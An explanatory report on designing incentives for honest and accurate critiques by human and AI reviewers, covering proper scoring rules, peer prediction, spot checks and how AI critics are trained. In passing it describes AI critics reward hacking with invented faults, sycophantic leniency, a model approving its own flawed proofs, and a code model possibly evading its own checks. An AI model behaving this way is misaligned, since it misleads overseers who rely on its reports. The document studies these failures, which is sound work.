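# Incentives for Honest and Accurate Critiques by Human and AI Reviewers

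## What a reviewer can be rewarded for

A critique judges a piece of work and names problems in it, and it may include a score. Teachers critique essays, referees critique scientific papers, buyers review sellers, and engineers review each other's code. AI systems now write critiques too, often of other AI systems' work. The person or system that writes a critique is the reviewer, or critic. The reviewed party is the author, seller, student, firm or model whose work or conduct the critique judges.

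Good critiques take effort and sometimes antagonize people, so institutions that depend on them commonly reward reviewers with a fee, a grade, a reputation or, for an AI system, a score used to train it. Whoever sets the reward can seldom observe the quality of a critique directly, so they reward a measurable proxy, which gives reviewers a reason to produce the proxy instead of quality. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, applies this familiar result from economics to the automated review of science, where she expects effort to shift towards whatever the reviewing system can detect. She doubts that anyone can build a reviewer that can't be gamed, and thinks it more useful to ask which distortions a given measure will cause.

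### A fault in a file-path check

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the task is to write a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution checks whether the file's full path begins with "/safedir". This is unsafe because files in a directory called "/safedir_private" would pass, and a symbolic link (an entry that points to a file elsewhere) can bypass the check. CriticGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to find errors in code, flagged the line and recommended a more robust comparison.

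Any reviewer who notices this flaw has to decide whether to mention it, how serious to call it and how to explain it. If the reviewer mentions it, the author must spend time checking the claim and will trust the reviewer less if it turns out to be wrong. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) express the trade-off as a sum: the probability that the finding is correct times the cost it saves, minus the cost of checking it, minus the probability that it is wrong times the cost of a false alarm. A comment about a typing error in a private notebook can therefore do net harm even when it is true. Severity depends on how the code is used, since the same hole matters far more on a public server than in a script that one person runs at home. An explanation that names a directory that slips through lets the author confirm the problem in a minute,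 which is more helpful than accurately calling the code "insecure".

Critiques are also hard to rank against each other. McAleese and colleagues asked whether a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim is better than one that makes two trivial points and no mistakes. They asked raters separately about completeness, invented or petty problems, and overall helpfulness, rather than relying on a single number.

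Accuracy is how closely a critique matches the real quality and the real faults of the work. Honesty is whether the critique reports what the reviewer believes. The file-path check shows how the two come apart:

- A reviewer who has never met the directory-name trick reads the code with care and approves it. The critique is honest and wrong.
- Another reviewer thinks the code is fine but knows that colleagues distrust AI-written code, and so calls the path check unsafe. The verdict is right by luck, and dishonest.
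- Someone else gives the code a failing mark, which it deserves, and justifies the mark with a crash that never happens. The score is accurate and the critique is not. An author who relies on it will hunt for the crash and leave the hole open.

A reviewer's verdict can be dishonest even if it turns out to be correct. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives an example from Sartre in which a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The prisoner believes this is false, but the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional definition, the prisoner lied even though his statement was true. Silence doesn't count as lying under that definition unless it is an agreed signal. Approval in code review is such a signal, so a reviewer who notices a flaw and approves the code without mentioning it is still being dishonest.

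People disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) avoid this dispute in *The MASK Benchmark* by defining a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it isn't pressured to deceive. They test honesty by comparing that belief with what the model states under pressure, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts. They think developers often mistake accuracy for honesty, so a model that is only more accurate appears more honest.

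### Agreement and back-evaluation

An agreement reward is pay, a grade or a training reward that rises as the reviewer's verdict approaches a reference judgement or another reviewer's verdict. A reference judgement is a verdict that the people running the scheme treat as correct, such as an expert's grade, a later audit, a known answer or a consensus. For the file-path function, it might be a security engineer's "fail". The verdict used for comparison comes from outside the exchange between reviewer and author, and the reward usually depends on the reviewer's verdict alone, not the explanation. Any error in the reference also distorts the reward. If the engineer missed the security hole and passed the function, a reviewer who failed it for that hole would receive a lower reward.

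Trusted judgements are expensive, so schemes often rely on spot checks, which compare only a random sample of critiques with a trusted judgement. When reviewers state a probability ("90 per cent likely to be unsafe"), a proper scoring rule sets the payment so that they expect to earn most by stating the probability they actually believe. When there is no trusted judgement to compare with, peer prediction methods reward a report for its statistical relation to other reviewers' reports.

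In a back-evaluation, the reviewed party rates the critique. This rating can capture whether the comments were clear and whether the author could use them, which an agreement reward tends to miss. However, the reviewed party has a stake in the verdict and may know less about the fault than the reviewer does.

Patchan, Schunn and Clark (2017), in *Accountability in peer assessment*, compared these rewards in a large undergraduate course. Some students expected a reviewing grade based on how consistent their ratings were with those of other students who had read the same papers, some expected one based on how helpful the authors found their comments, and some expected both to count. Patchan and colleagues note that a grade for consistency does not teach anyone to apply the criteria properly, and that authors who rate helpfulness may mark down an unfavourable review out of resentment or undervalue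 a comment because acting on it would mean a lot of rewriting.

Some rewards resemble back-evaluation but depend on what the recipient does rather than what they think of the critique. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, reward a critic for how much another model's code improves after that model reads the critique. Trębacz and colleagues count how often a comment leads the author to change the code, and they also track authors' reactions to comments. These two measures can differ, since an author may resent a comment about the path check but still fix it, or may thank the reviewer and change nothing.

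### How a critique can go wrong

The same failures turn up in classrooms, marketplaces and AI training, and most of them are a reasonable response to some reward.

- Low effort: the reviewer gives a verdict without properly examining the work. Programmers call an approval of this sort a rubber stamp.
- Conformity: the reviewer reports what the reference, or the other reviewers, will probably say, and keeps a differing opinion back.
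- Leniency: the verdict is milder than the work deserves, perhaps because the reviewer wants to be liked or fears trouble. Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, often takes this form. Self-review invites it too; Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, noticed that their model would declare its own proofs correct where a separate critic easily found flaws.
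- Exaggeration: a small fault becomes a grave one, or the reviewer pads the critique with quibbles to look thorough.
- Invented faults: the critique names problems that do not exist. The reviewer may know this or may sincerely be mistaken. The remedy that Shao and colleagues propose is meta-verification, which means checking whether the problems in a critique exist and justify its score.
- Retaliation: the reviewed party punishes the reviewer for an unfavourable critique, for example with a low back-evaluation. The harm to critiques comes mostly in advance, from reviewers who expect the punishment and soften what they write.
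- Collusion: reviewers agree on a common answer, or reviewer and reviewed party exchange favours. A related worry arises when one AI model both writes and reviews code, as at OpenAI, where Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model has learned to get round its own checks. Their indirect measures had shown no serious weakening by late 2025.

Several of these can occur in one critique. A reviewer who has not read the code may copy the expected verdict and make up a fault to support it.

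### How training rewards an AI critic

A language model writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece partly at random, so the same request can yield many different critiques. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several critiques of one piece of work, a scoring procedure gives each a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters to make critiques like the high-scoring ones more likely. The cycle then repeats many times with other pieces of work.

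Suppose the model writes four critiques of the file-path function. One identifies the hole and fails the code, one praises the code and passes it, one complains about variable names and passes it, and one fails it for an imaginary crash. If the reward depends only on whether the verdict matches an expert's "fail", the first and last critiques both earn full reward, and training strengthens both habits. If the reward is instead a rating from an author who was hoping to be finished, the critique that praises the code may score highest. The critique with the imaginary crash is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high measured reward without doing what the designers wanted to encourage.

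A critic can be rewarded for critiques that people rate highly or for scores close to an expert's. At OpenAI, contractors rated sampled critiques, and McAleese and colleagues trained a reward model to predict those ratings. They then trained the critic using the predicted ratings, which cost far less than new human ones. Contractors tended to rate critiques they had written themselves higher than independent raters did, so a rater's self-interest can affect the ratings even when no author's feelings are at stake. Shao and colleagues started with experts' scores for mathematical proofs and based the reward on how close the critic's score was to the expert's.

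"Reward" therefore means much the same thing for a student and for a model: a quantity that makes some critiques more likely than others. But people respond to the reward they believe applies, while a model is shaped by the reward that the training program actually computes. Only 30 per cent of the 287 students whom Patchan and colleagues studied had correctly understood which reward applied to them, and such a misunderstanding can undo a well-designed incentive. In training, a bug in the reward code will shape the model regardless of what its designers say the reward is. However, models can also learn what earns a reward and reason about it. Shao and colleagues set out to make their proof-writing model "explicitly aware of its reward function" by teaching it to assess proofs as the critic does.

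### Why critiques of AI outputs matter

People increasingly cannot check AI outputs unaided, partly because there is so much to check. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average human-submitted code change at Meta roughly doubled in size in a year and the number of changes per developer rose by half, while the share reviewed within a day fell. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), developers at a large software company described pressure to approve quickly and code that passes its tests but is subtly wrong. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises research showing that many AI-generated changes get no review, and that people who do take part often steer the AI agent instead of examining its code independently.

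Checking results can also be difficult. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts with claims about 372 open problems. In a hostile opinion paper, *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object that human attention is too scarce to sort the valuable results from the rest. Even a mechanical check may not settle the reader's question. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a proof that came with a computer-verified version. Mathematicians later showed that the verified argument differs from the one in the accompanying paper, although it probably does solve the problem.

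The difficulty also affects how AI systems learn. Developers train assistants partly on human ratings of their answers, and a rater who cannot spot the hole in the file-path function will reward code that contains it. McAleese and colleagues thought in 2024 that typical people could no longer judge model outputs consistently without help. A critic can provide some of that help. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people found more faults when they could read a model's critiques.

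A person who cannot judge the work may be unable to judge a critique of it either. Relying on a critic is still plausible because checking a specific complaint takes less skill than finding it. Shao and colleagues make this argument for mathematical proofs, and the file-path case supports it, since anyone can create a directory with a similar name and see whether its files open. The argument is weaker for faults that a critique leaves out, because an approving critique gives its reader nothing specific to test.

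### What each kind of evidence can show

Theorists can work out what a reviewer who wants the largest expected reward would do under stated assumptions. They can prove that honest reporting is in a reviewer's interest under a given rule, or that the rule also permits an uninformative equilibrium, in which all reviewers give the same empty answer and none gains by changing alone. Finding out how often real reviewers reach such an equilibrium requires observation.

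When researchers randomly assign people to different rewards, a difference between the groups probably comes from the reward. But most of the students in Patchan and colleagues' experiment had misunderstood which reward they had been assigned, so the researchers compared them by the reward they believed applied, which was not randomly assigned. Diligent students may have been more likely both to expect a grade for helpfulness and to write good comments.

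Records from working systems cover real stakes and far more cases, but those cases are seldom assigned at random. Meta's automated reviewer has handled more than 535,000 changes, and engineers later undo those changes much less often than others. However, it accepts only changes that already look low-risk, so the lower rate doesn't show that its critiques are better than a person's. Selection can also make a tool look worse. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for review reported slightly more trouble keeping up, but interviews suggest that they turned to the tool because they were overloaded. The researchers warn against treating the correlation as an effect of the tool.

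Researchers can retrain an AI critic with only the reward changed and read every critique it then writes, which they can't do with a human reviewer. They still need a way to grade the critiques. Shao and colleagues measured their critic's improvement with the same meta-verifier that had supplied part of its reward, so the result may partly reflect skill at satisfying that grader. Trębacz and colleagues used a list of faults that people had already confirmed. A test like that scores a real fault that everyone had missed no higher than an invented one.

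## What theory says about rewarding agreement

The theory is simplest when the truth about a work eventually comes out. For example, a reviewer reads some code and states a probability, r, that it contains a serious fault. An audit later establishes whether the fault exists, and x is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The scheme's organizers want a payment formula under which reviewers expect to earn the most by stating what they believe.

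### Paying for closeness to the truth

Of two similar payment rules, only the quadratic one, which pays 1 − (r − x)² for a report r and an outcome x, rewards honesty. The linear rule pays 1 − |r − x|. Both pay 1 for a confident correct report, nothing for a confident mistake, and more in between as the report gets closer to the outcome.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 0.7 chance of a fault. Under the quadratic rule, reporting 0.7 earns 0.91 if the fault exists and 0.51 if it doesn't, which averages 0.79. Reporting 1 earns either 1 or nothing and averages 0.70, so exaggerating lowers the reviewer's average pay. Under the linear rule, the honest report earns 0.70 or 0.30 and averages 0.58, while reporting 1 still averages 0.70, so the reviewer earns more on average by claiming to be certain.

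If a reviewer believes with probability p that there is a fault and reports r, expected pay under the quadratic rule is 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)². The report affects only the last term, so reporting anything other than p lowers expected pay by the square of the difference. Expected pay under the linear rule is 1 − p + (2p − 1)r. This is a straight line in r, so the best report is 1 if the reviewer thinks a fault more likely than not, and 0 otherwise. A reviewer who is 51 per cent sure of a fault and one who is 99 per cent sure will both report 1.

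More generally, the linear rule elicits the median of a belief. Suppose the reference is an expert's grade between 0 and 1, and the reviewer expects 0.8 with probability 0.6 and 0.2 with probability 0.4. Raising the report slightly moves it closer to any grade above it and farther from any grade below it by the same amount. This increases the expected reward as long as more than half the probability lies above the report, so the best report here is 0.8. The quadratic rule elicits the mean, 0.56. For a yes-or-no fault that the reviewer believes is real with probability 0.7, the median is 1. This is good enough for a scheme that only needs a verdict, because the report still falls on the likelier side, but the report doesn't show the reviewer's doubt.

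The quadratic rule is strictly proper, which means that a reviewer earns less on average by reporting anything other than their true belief. *On a Reliable Peer-Review Process* (Carvalho and Larson, 2013) lists the best-known strictly proper rules, including a quadratic and a logarithmic one. It also shows that such a rule stays strictly proper if the operator multiplies it by a positive number or adds a constant, so payments can fit any budget. The formula 1 − (r − x)² is the paper's quadratic rule after such a rescaling. The logarithmic rule pays the logarithm of the probability the reviewer gave to what happened. It has no lower limit, so a reviewer who reports zero chance of a fault that turns out to exist would owe an infinite amount.

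A proper rule also gives reviewers some reason to investigate further. Under the quadratic rule, a reviewer who has no idea and reports 0.5 earns 0.75 whatever the audit's result, while one who finds the answer earns 1. Whether the difference justifies the extra work depends on the size of the payments.

### When the reference is an opinion

Audits that reveal the truth are rare. More often x is a supervisor's verdict, which the reviewer can predict fairly well. A proper scoring rule still elicits an honest probability, but it is the probability that the supervisor will object.

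Suppose the reviewer from the last example still believes there is a 0.7 chance of a fault, but has heard the supervisor praise the code and so puts the chance of a failing verdict at 0.2. Under the same quadratic formula, the reviewer's pay averages 0.84 for reporting 0.2 and 0.59 for reporting 0.7, so the reviewer earns more by hiding the likely fault.

Canice Prendergast's "A Theory of Yes Men" (1993) models a firm that employs a worker to find something out, such as whether a project is any good. The firm can't verify the answer, so it compares the worker's report with a supervisor's own imperfect impression and pays more when the two are close. This motivates the worker to investigate, because learning about the project also helps the worker predict the supervisor's impression. But the worker also has some hint of that impression, and the best prediction combines the hint with the worker's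 findings. The report therefore leans towards what the supervisor already thinks, and the firm learns less than the worker knows.

When pay depends on matching the supervisor's opinion, conforming is profitable even if the supervisor isn't vain and the worker isn't timid. A flat wage would remove the reason to conform, but also the reason to investigate, and Prendergast concludes that a firm may sometimes do better by giving up incentive pay to get honest reports. The conflict between honesty and effort disappears if the worker has no hint of the supervisor's opinion, which is a good argument for keeping reference verdicts secret until the reviews are in. But someone who has worked under the same supervisor for years can predict the verdict without seeing it, and so could a model trained on thousands of one grader's scores.

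### Comments that earn nothing

Even a perfect reference usually covers only the verdict. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's multitask model (1991) explains what happens to the rest of the job. In the model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. The worker shifts time between tasks until another hour on any of them brings the same benefit. If the employer raises the pay for a measured task, an hour on it brings more benefit, so the worker moves time to it from unmeasured tasks. The standard example is teachers whose pay depends on test scores, who have reason to neglect whatever the test leaves out.

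A reviewer has a measured task, the score, and an unmeasured one, the comments. A referee might normally spend an hour settling on a score and two hours writing advice because they want to help the author. A bonus for accurate scores makes it worthwhile to move one of those two hours to the score. The score improves and the advice gets shorter, but the operator sees only the better score. Holmström and Milgrom show that weak incentives, or simply a fixed wage, can be the best policy for this reason, even if the measure is perfectly accurate.

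The argument is weaker where the same activity helps with both scoring and commenting. Reading the file-path function closely helps a reviewer both score it and explain what is wrong with it, so a bonus for the score could improve the comments up to a point. The bonus doesn't encourage work that benefits only the author, such as naming a directory that slips through the check. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. One reviewer could give scores for a bonus while another writes comments for a flat fee.

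### Matching another reviewer

Without a trusted verdict, an operator has to use peer prediction. Suppose 10 per cent of works are flawed. A reviewer who examines a work carefully forms a private impression, "flawed" or "sound", which is right 80 per cent of the time. Reviewers' mistakes are independent. Each reviewer then reports one of the two words.

In this literature, an honest report gives the reviewer's own impression, which differs slightly from a considered belief. Flawed works are so uncommon that 18 of every 26 "flawed" impressions are false alarms, and a reviewer who forms one should still put the chance of a flaw at only about 0.31. The operator still wants the impression reported, because a second independent "flawed" impression raises the chance to 0.64 and a third raises it to 0.88.

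The simplest scheme, output agreement, pays a reviewer 1 if their report matches that of a randomly chosen peer and 0 otherwise. Consider a reviewer who saw "flawed" and so puts the probability that the work is flawed at 0.31 and that it is sound at 0.69. The peer will say "flawed" 80 per cent of the time if the work is flawed, and 20 per cent of the time, by mistake, if it is sound. The overall probability that the peer says "flawed" is therefore 0.385. Saying "sound" matches with probability 0.615, so the reviewer earns more on average by suppressing the flaw.

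Carvalho and Larson also score reviewers against each other, and they prove that reviewers maximize their expected scores by reporting honestly. The proof assumes that reviewers know nothing about a manuscript's quality beforehand, so that every grade is equally likely. With five grades, a reviewer who has read the paper then assigns a 2 in 6 chance to a peer choosing the same grade and 1 in 6 to each of the others, so the reviewer's own grade is the best guess of the peer's. If reviewers know that most works are sound, the assumption is false and the proof no longer applies.

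A second weakness of plain matching is that it can reward reviewers more for not reading the paper. If everyone says "sound" without reading anything, every pair matches and everyone earns 1, whereas pairs match only 68 per cent of the time when everyone works hard and reports honestly. Nobody gains by being the only honest reviewer when all the others say "sound", so this is an uninformative equilibrium. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues note in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) that every peer-prediction scheme has at least one such equilibrium. They add that the early schemes could be worse than offering no reward, because they gave people who would have told the truth anyway a reason to coordinate. Designers can't eliminate these equilibria, so they try to make honesty pay more.

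### Paying more for rare agreements

In *A Truth Serum for Large-Scale Evaluations*, Kamble, Marn and colleagues (2018) also pay reviewers for matching answers, but pay more for unusual matches. If two reviewers agree on an answer, each receives a constant divided by the square root of the probability that two honest reviewers would both give that answer. In the example, two honest reviewers both say "flawed" for about 10 per cent of works and both say "sound" for about 58 per cent. With a constant of 1, a match on "flawed" pays 1/√0.10, or about 3.16, and a match on "sound" pays 1/√0.58, or about 1.31.

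The reviewer who saw "flawed" now expects a reward of 0.385 × 3.16, about 1.22, for saying so and 0.615 × 1.31, about 0.81, for saying "sound". Honesty also has the higher expected reward after a "sound" impression, 1.03 against 0.68. In general, honesty does at least as well as misreporting whenever the probability that the first reviewer sees "flawed" and the second sees "sound" is no more than the square root of the product of the two agreement probabilities. Here that probability is 0.16 and the square root is √(0.10 × 0.58), or 0.24. Kamble and colleagues point out that the condition always holds when reviewers' impressions are independent draws from the same distribution for each work. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

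An operator doesn't know these probabilities in advance and has to estimate them from reports on other works. Doing so also removes the advantage of blind agreement. If the operator fixed the prices at 3.16 and 1.31, reviewers who all said "sound" would earn 1.31 each, more than the 1.08 that honest reviewers average. But if the operator recalculates the prices from the actual reports, unanimous "sound" reports make the divisor 1, so each reviewer earns only 1. Kamble and colleagues prove that, given enough works, honest reviewers earn at least nearly as much as they would in any other equilibrium in which all reviewers behave alike. In this example, though, honesty earns only 0.08 more than blind agreement. Estimating the probabilities also requires a large pool of works, though each reviewer need only review one.

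### Subtracting agreement that was likely anyway

Multi-task rules use each reviewer's other reports instead. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, pay 1 when two reviewers agree about the same work, then subtract the agreement expected from their general habits. They estimate those habits from works that only one of the two has reviewed. Shnayder and colleagues describe an equivalent version in which the operator takes one report from each reviewer, about different works, and deducts 1 if the two reports match.

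Honest reviewers agree about the same work 68 per cent of the time. Each says "flawed" about 26 per cent of works and "sound" about 74 per cent, so their reports on unrelated works match with probability 0.26² + 0.74², or about 0.615. The difference, roughly 0.065, is the expected reward for honesty. Reviewers who always say "sound" agree about everything, including unrelated works, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. A reviewer who says "sound" blindly while the others are honest also earns 0, and so does one who tosses a coin. (A simplified formula in one of Dasgupta and Ghosh's proofs would give 0.032, because a factor of 2 has dropped out. Their definition gives 0.065.)

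Under this rule, a reviewer who has found a flaw expects a higher reward for reporting it. A report of "flawed" matches a peer's report on the same work with probability 0.385 and a peer's report on an unrelated work with probability 0.26. The rule subtracts the second from the first, for a net gain of 0.125. For a report of "sound", the probabilities are 0.615 and 0.74, for a net loss of 0.125. The more common answer no longer has an advantage, because the rule subtracts the matches it would get on unrelated work.

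Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that, for judgements with two possible answers, careful work followed by honest reporting is an equilibrium under their rule, and that no other equilibrium pays reviewers more. When reviewers choose among more than two grades, honest reporting can earn them less than coordinated misreporting. For example, if one reviewer gives an essay 1 out of 5, a peer is more likely to give it 2, and the two can earn more by agreeing to report 1 whenever they think the essay deserves 1 or 2. Using 325,523 peer assessments of 104 questions from online courses, Shnayder and colleagues found that the condition under which the rule works held for about a third of the questions with three grades and for none of those with more.

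A scoring rule called correlated agreement counts two grades as a match whenever one makes the other more likely than usual, so a 1 and a 2 can count as agreement. Under this rule, no strategy earns more than honesty, and reviewers who don't look at the work earn less. The guarantee is weaker than for judgements with only two options, because other strategies that use the reviewer's impression may earn as much as honesty. The operator also has to know which grades tend to go together or learn this from many reports.

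The multi-task rule also gives reviewers a weaker motive to read carefully when flawed works are rare. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) applies the rule to web pages that a language model summarises, and derives a formula for its expected value. For two reviewers who each judge every work, the expected value is 2π(1 − π) multiplied by both reviewers' informativeness. Here π is the share of flawed works, and informativeness is how much more often a reviewer says "flawed" about a flawed work than about a sound one. With π at 0.1 and each reviewer's informativeness at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, the formula gives 0.065 again. If only 1 per cent of works are flawed, it gives 0.007, so the operator would have to pay about nine times as much per unit to provide the same motive for careful reading.

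### Asking reviewers to predict opinion

In another group of methods, reviewers report what they expect other people to say. In the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each reviewer gives an answer and also predicts what share of reviewers will give each answer. The scheme rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In the running example, a reviewer who saw "flawed" predicts that 38.5 per cent of reviewers will say "flawed", while one who saw "sound" predicts 21.6 per cent. If the work is flawed, 80 per cent say so, but the average prediction was about 35 per cent, so "flawed" earns a large bonus. Reviewers do best by answering honestly because people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than others do.

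The guarantee depends on having a very large number of reviewers for each work. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider that impractical when every report requires payment or takes up a student's time. They also describe a version for small groups in which reviewers earn the maximum reward if they all give the same answer, whatever they saw. Shnayder and colleagues object to asking for predictions at all, because the forms are cumbersome and people reason badly about probabilities.

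Scientific papers can collect reviews for years, so a scheme can also compare a review with later opinion. In *TrueReview*, De Alfaro and Faella (2017) propose an open system in which reviewers rate papers after publication and earn bonus points for anticipating later reviewers' conclusions. The bonus has two parts. The first, informativeness, is the squared difference between the average rating before the review and the average rating after it. The second is a discount that grows with the squared distance between the reviewer's own rating and the later average.

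Suppose a paper has an average rating of 4 out of 10, and a reviewer gives it 8. If later ratings average 8, informativeness is 16 and there is no discount, so the reviewer earns 16 points. A reviewer who copied the existing 4 would miss the later average by 4 and earn less. A reviewer who gives 8 to a paper already rated 8 earns nothing if the rating stays there. De Alfaro and Faella exclude earlier ratings from the accuracy calculation because otherwise a late reviewer could score well by repeating the average.

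In one simulation, 1,000 reviewers chose among 1,000 papers. In the version where reviewers took earlier ratings into account, 8 per cent of the initial error in the ratings remained after 3,000 reviews under a well-tuned bonus, compared with 30 per cent when reviewers picked papers at random. When reviewers chose papers for expected accuracy alone, 79 per cent of the error remained. They concentrated on papers that already had many ratings, where the later average was easy to predict, and ignored about 700 papers. All the simulated reviewers were honest, so rewarding agreement can misdirect attention even when reviewers report truthfully.

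The case for honesty in TrueReview is weaker. De Alfaro and Faella prove that honest rating is an equilibrium if reviewers' private estimates are unbiased and independent, but they acknowledge that everyone giving the same constant rating is also an equilibrium. Reviews also partly influence the later ratings they are judged against. In the model, the next reviewer trusts the posted rating, so when a reviewer inflates it, the next rating rises by most of the same amount. The inflation adds only its square divided by (n + 1)² to the reviewer's expected squared error, where n is the reviewer's place in the queue. If the ninth reviewer inflates a rating by two points, that error rises by only 0.04.

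### Superficial cues and spot checks

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, found a gap in the proofs for all schemes that rely only on reviewers' reports. The proofs assume that each reviewer has one piece of information about a work. Real reviewers can also see an essay's length, its neatness and the number of grammatical mistakes on the first page. These cues take no effort to observe and are the same for everyone, so reviewers can use them to coordinate their reports.

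Suppose a tenth of works have sloppy formatting, which is unrelated to their quality, and every reviewer marks those works "flawed" and the rest "sound". Reviewers then agree about every work. Their reports on two unrelated works match with probability 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, so the multi-task rule pays 1 − 0.82 = 0.18, nearly three times what it pays for honest reading. The square-root rule pays 1.26, compared with 1.08 for honest reading. Under either rule, an operator who sees only the reports can't tell whether reviewers are judging quality or formatting. Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme of this kind can guarantee that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium for everyone unless the operator already knows how reviewers' impressions are distributed.

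Comparing reviews with a trusted verdict breaks the tie, because a teaching assistant who reads the essay properly won't reward the formatting. But even if the trusted verdict is always right, a reviewer paid simply for matching it averages 0.9 by always saying "sound", since 90 per cent of works are sound, and only 0.8 by reading honestly. The operator can correct for this by paying 9 for a correct "flawed" and 1 for a correct "sound". An honest reviewer then averages 1.44 per checked work, compared with 0.90 for one who always says "sound", always says "flawed" or goes by the formatting.

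The following table gives expected pay per work in the running example, before subtracting any cost of effort. The first two columns of figures are for a reviewer who saw "flawed" while the other reviewers report honestly. Amounts are comparable only within a row.

| Rule | Says "flawed" | Says "sound" | All honest | All always say "sound" | All go by formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain matching | 0.385 | 0.615 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
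| Square-root rule | 1.22 | 0.81 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Multi-task rule | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0.065 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Weighted spot check, per checked work | 2.77 | 0.69 | 1.44 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If spot checks cover a random tenth of works and the reviewer receives a flat fee for the others, honest reading gains 0.054 per work on average. The operator has to scale up the payments for checked works until this gain outweighs the effort of reading, and halving the number of checks requires doubling those payments. The reviewer's best choice doesn't depend on what anyone else does, so reviewers can't settle into a bad equilibrium.

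Gao and colleagues show that replacing the flat fee with a peer-prediction payment usually increases the number of checks the operator needs, even though it makes some use of the unchecked works. Reviewers who coordinate on formatting collect the peer-prediction payment on every unchecked work, so the checks have to outweigh that income as well as the effort of reading. Under a flat fee, the checks have to outweigh only the effort of reading. The paper is subtitled "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse" because the result held for every applicable peer-prediction scheme the researchers knew of.

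Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute that conclusion. They assume that reviewers choose how hard to work on a continuous scale and that the operator ranks them and pays prizes by rank. Noise in the scores makes effort less likely to decide the winner, so the operator wants a score that tracks effort closely. In their two-reviewer example, if the noise added by scoring has three times the variance of the natural variation in report quality, the prize must be twice as large as with no added noise. They rate a peer-prediction scheme by the share of works an operator would have to spot-check to motivate reviewers equally well. They cite earlier simulations in which peer prediction was competitive with checking 20 per cent of works, as long as reviewers were already working reasonably hard.

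The two results answer different questions. Xu and colleagues assume that reviewers report their impressions truthfully and ask only how much effort a given budget buys. This sets aside Gao and colleagues' worry that a whole group might base its reports on formatting. Gao and colleagues count only the number of checks and leave out the high stakes that a small number of checks requires. As Xu and colleagues point out, an operator could make rare checks effective by punishing bad reports harshly, but most real schemes can't make payments negative. The better choice depends on whether reviewers are likely to coordinate and on how much a trusted verdict costs.

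Combining rewards for agreement with some trusted checking can also work. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if there is any chance, however small, that each work's reviewers include a trusted and competent one, careful honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium of their scheme. Gao and colleagues describe a hierarchical design by other researchers in which staff check the top layer of students and each lower layer is scored against the one above. This design requires all students to know which layer they are in.

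### What the proofs assume

Most of these results require reviewers to share beliefs about how works and impressions are distributed. They don't all have to know the numbers, and under the square-root rule it is enough that everyone believes the works are similar and the reviewers interchangeable. Agreement rewards can fail when some reviewers see things that others can't. Most people who read the file-path function will not know the directory-name trick. If they pass code with the hole as readily as sound code, their informativeness for this fault is zero, and an expert whose reports are compared with theirs has an expected reward of zero under the multi-task formula, whatever the expert says. If code with the hole tends to look tidier than average, they may flag it less often than sound code. If they flag 10 per cent of code with the hole and 20 per cent of sound code, the expert's expected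 reward for honesty is about −0.01. Agreement rewards then discourage the most valuable critiques, and only a reference that accounts for the trick can fix this.

The results also assume that reviewers can't collude. Dasgupta and Ghosh hide reviewers' identities from each other, and Shnayder and colleagues shuffle the order of works so that nobody knows which reports the operator will compare. Without such measures, two friends could agree to call an essay "flawed" whenever it has an odd number of pages, and be paid reliably for matching. Friends who know they will be compared have an especially strong incentive to collude under the square-root rule, since a match on the rare answer pays more than twice as much as one on the common answer. Secrecy doesn't prevent the formatting strategy, which reviewers can adopt without communicating. A spot check catches both strategies, provided that the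 trusted judge isn't also swayed by page counts or formatting.

Careful reviewing takes effort, and in most of the theorems the operator makes up for this by scaling up payments until honest reading is worthwhile. The operator must therefore know roughly how much payment is enough and have the money to provide it. When the reward is a small part of a course grade, the operator may be unable to raise it enough. Reviewers who would need two hours to find a subtle flaw will then skim the work and guess, and their reports will be less informative for everyone whose reward depends on matching them.

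Shnayder and colleagues also explicitly assume that reviewers care about their report only because of the payment, an assumption that most real reviews violate. In the running example, a reviewer who saw "flawed" but says "sound" loses 0.25 of a unit under the multi-task rule. If the reviewer values the author's goodwill more than that, the reviewer gains by lying.

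## What theory says about letting the reviewed party rate the reviewer

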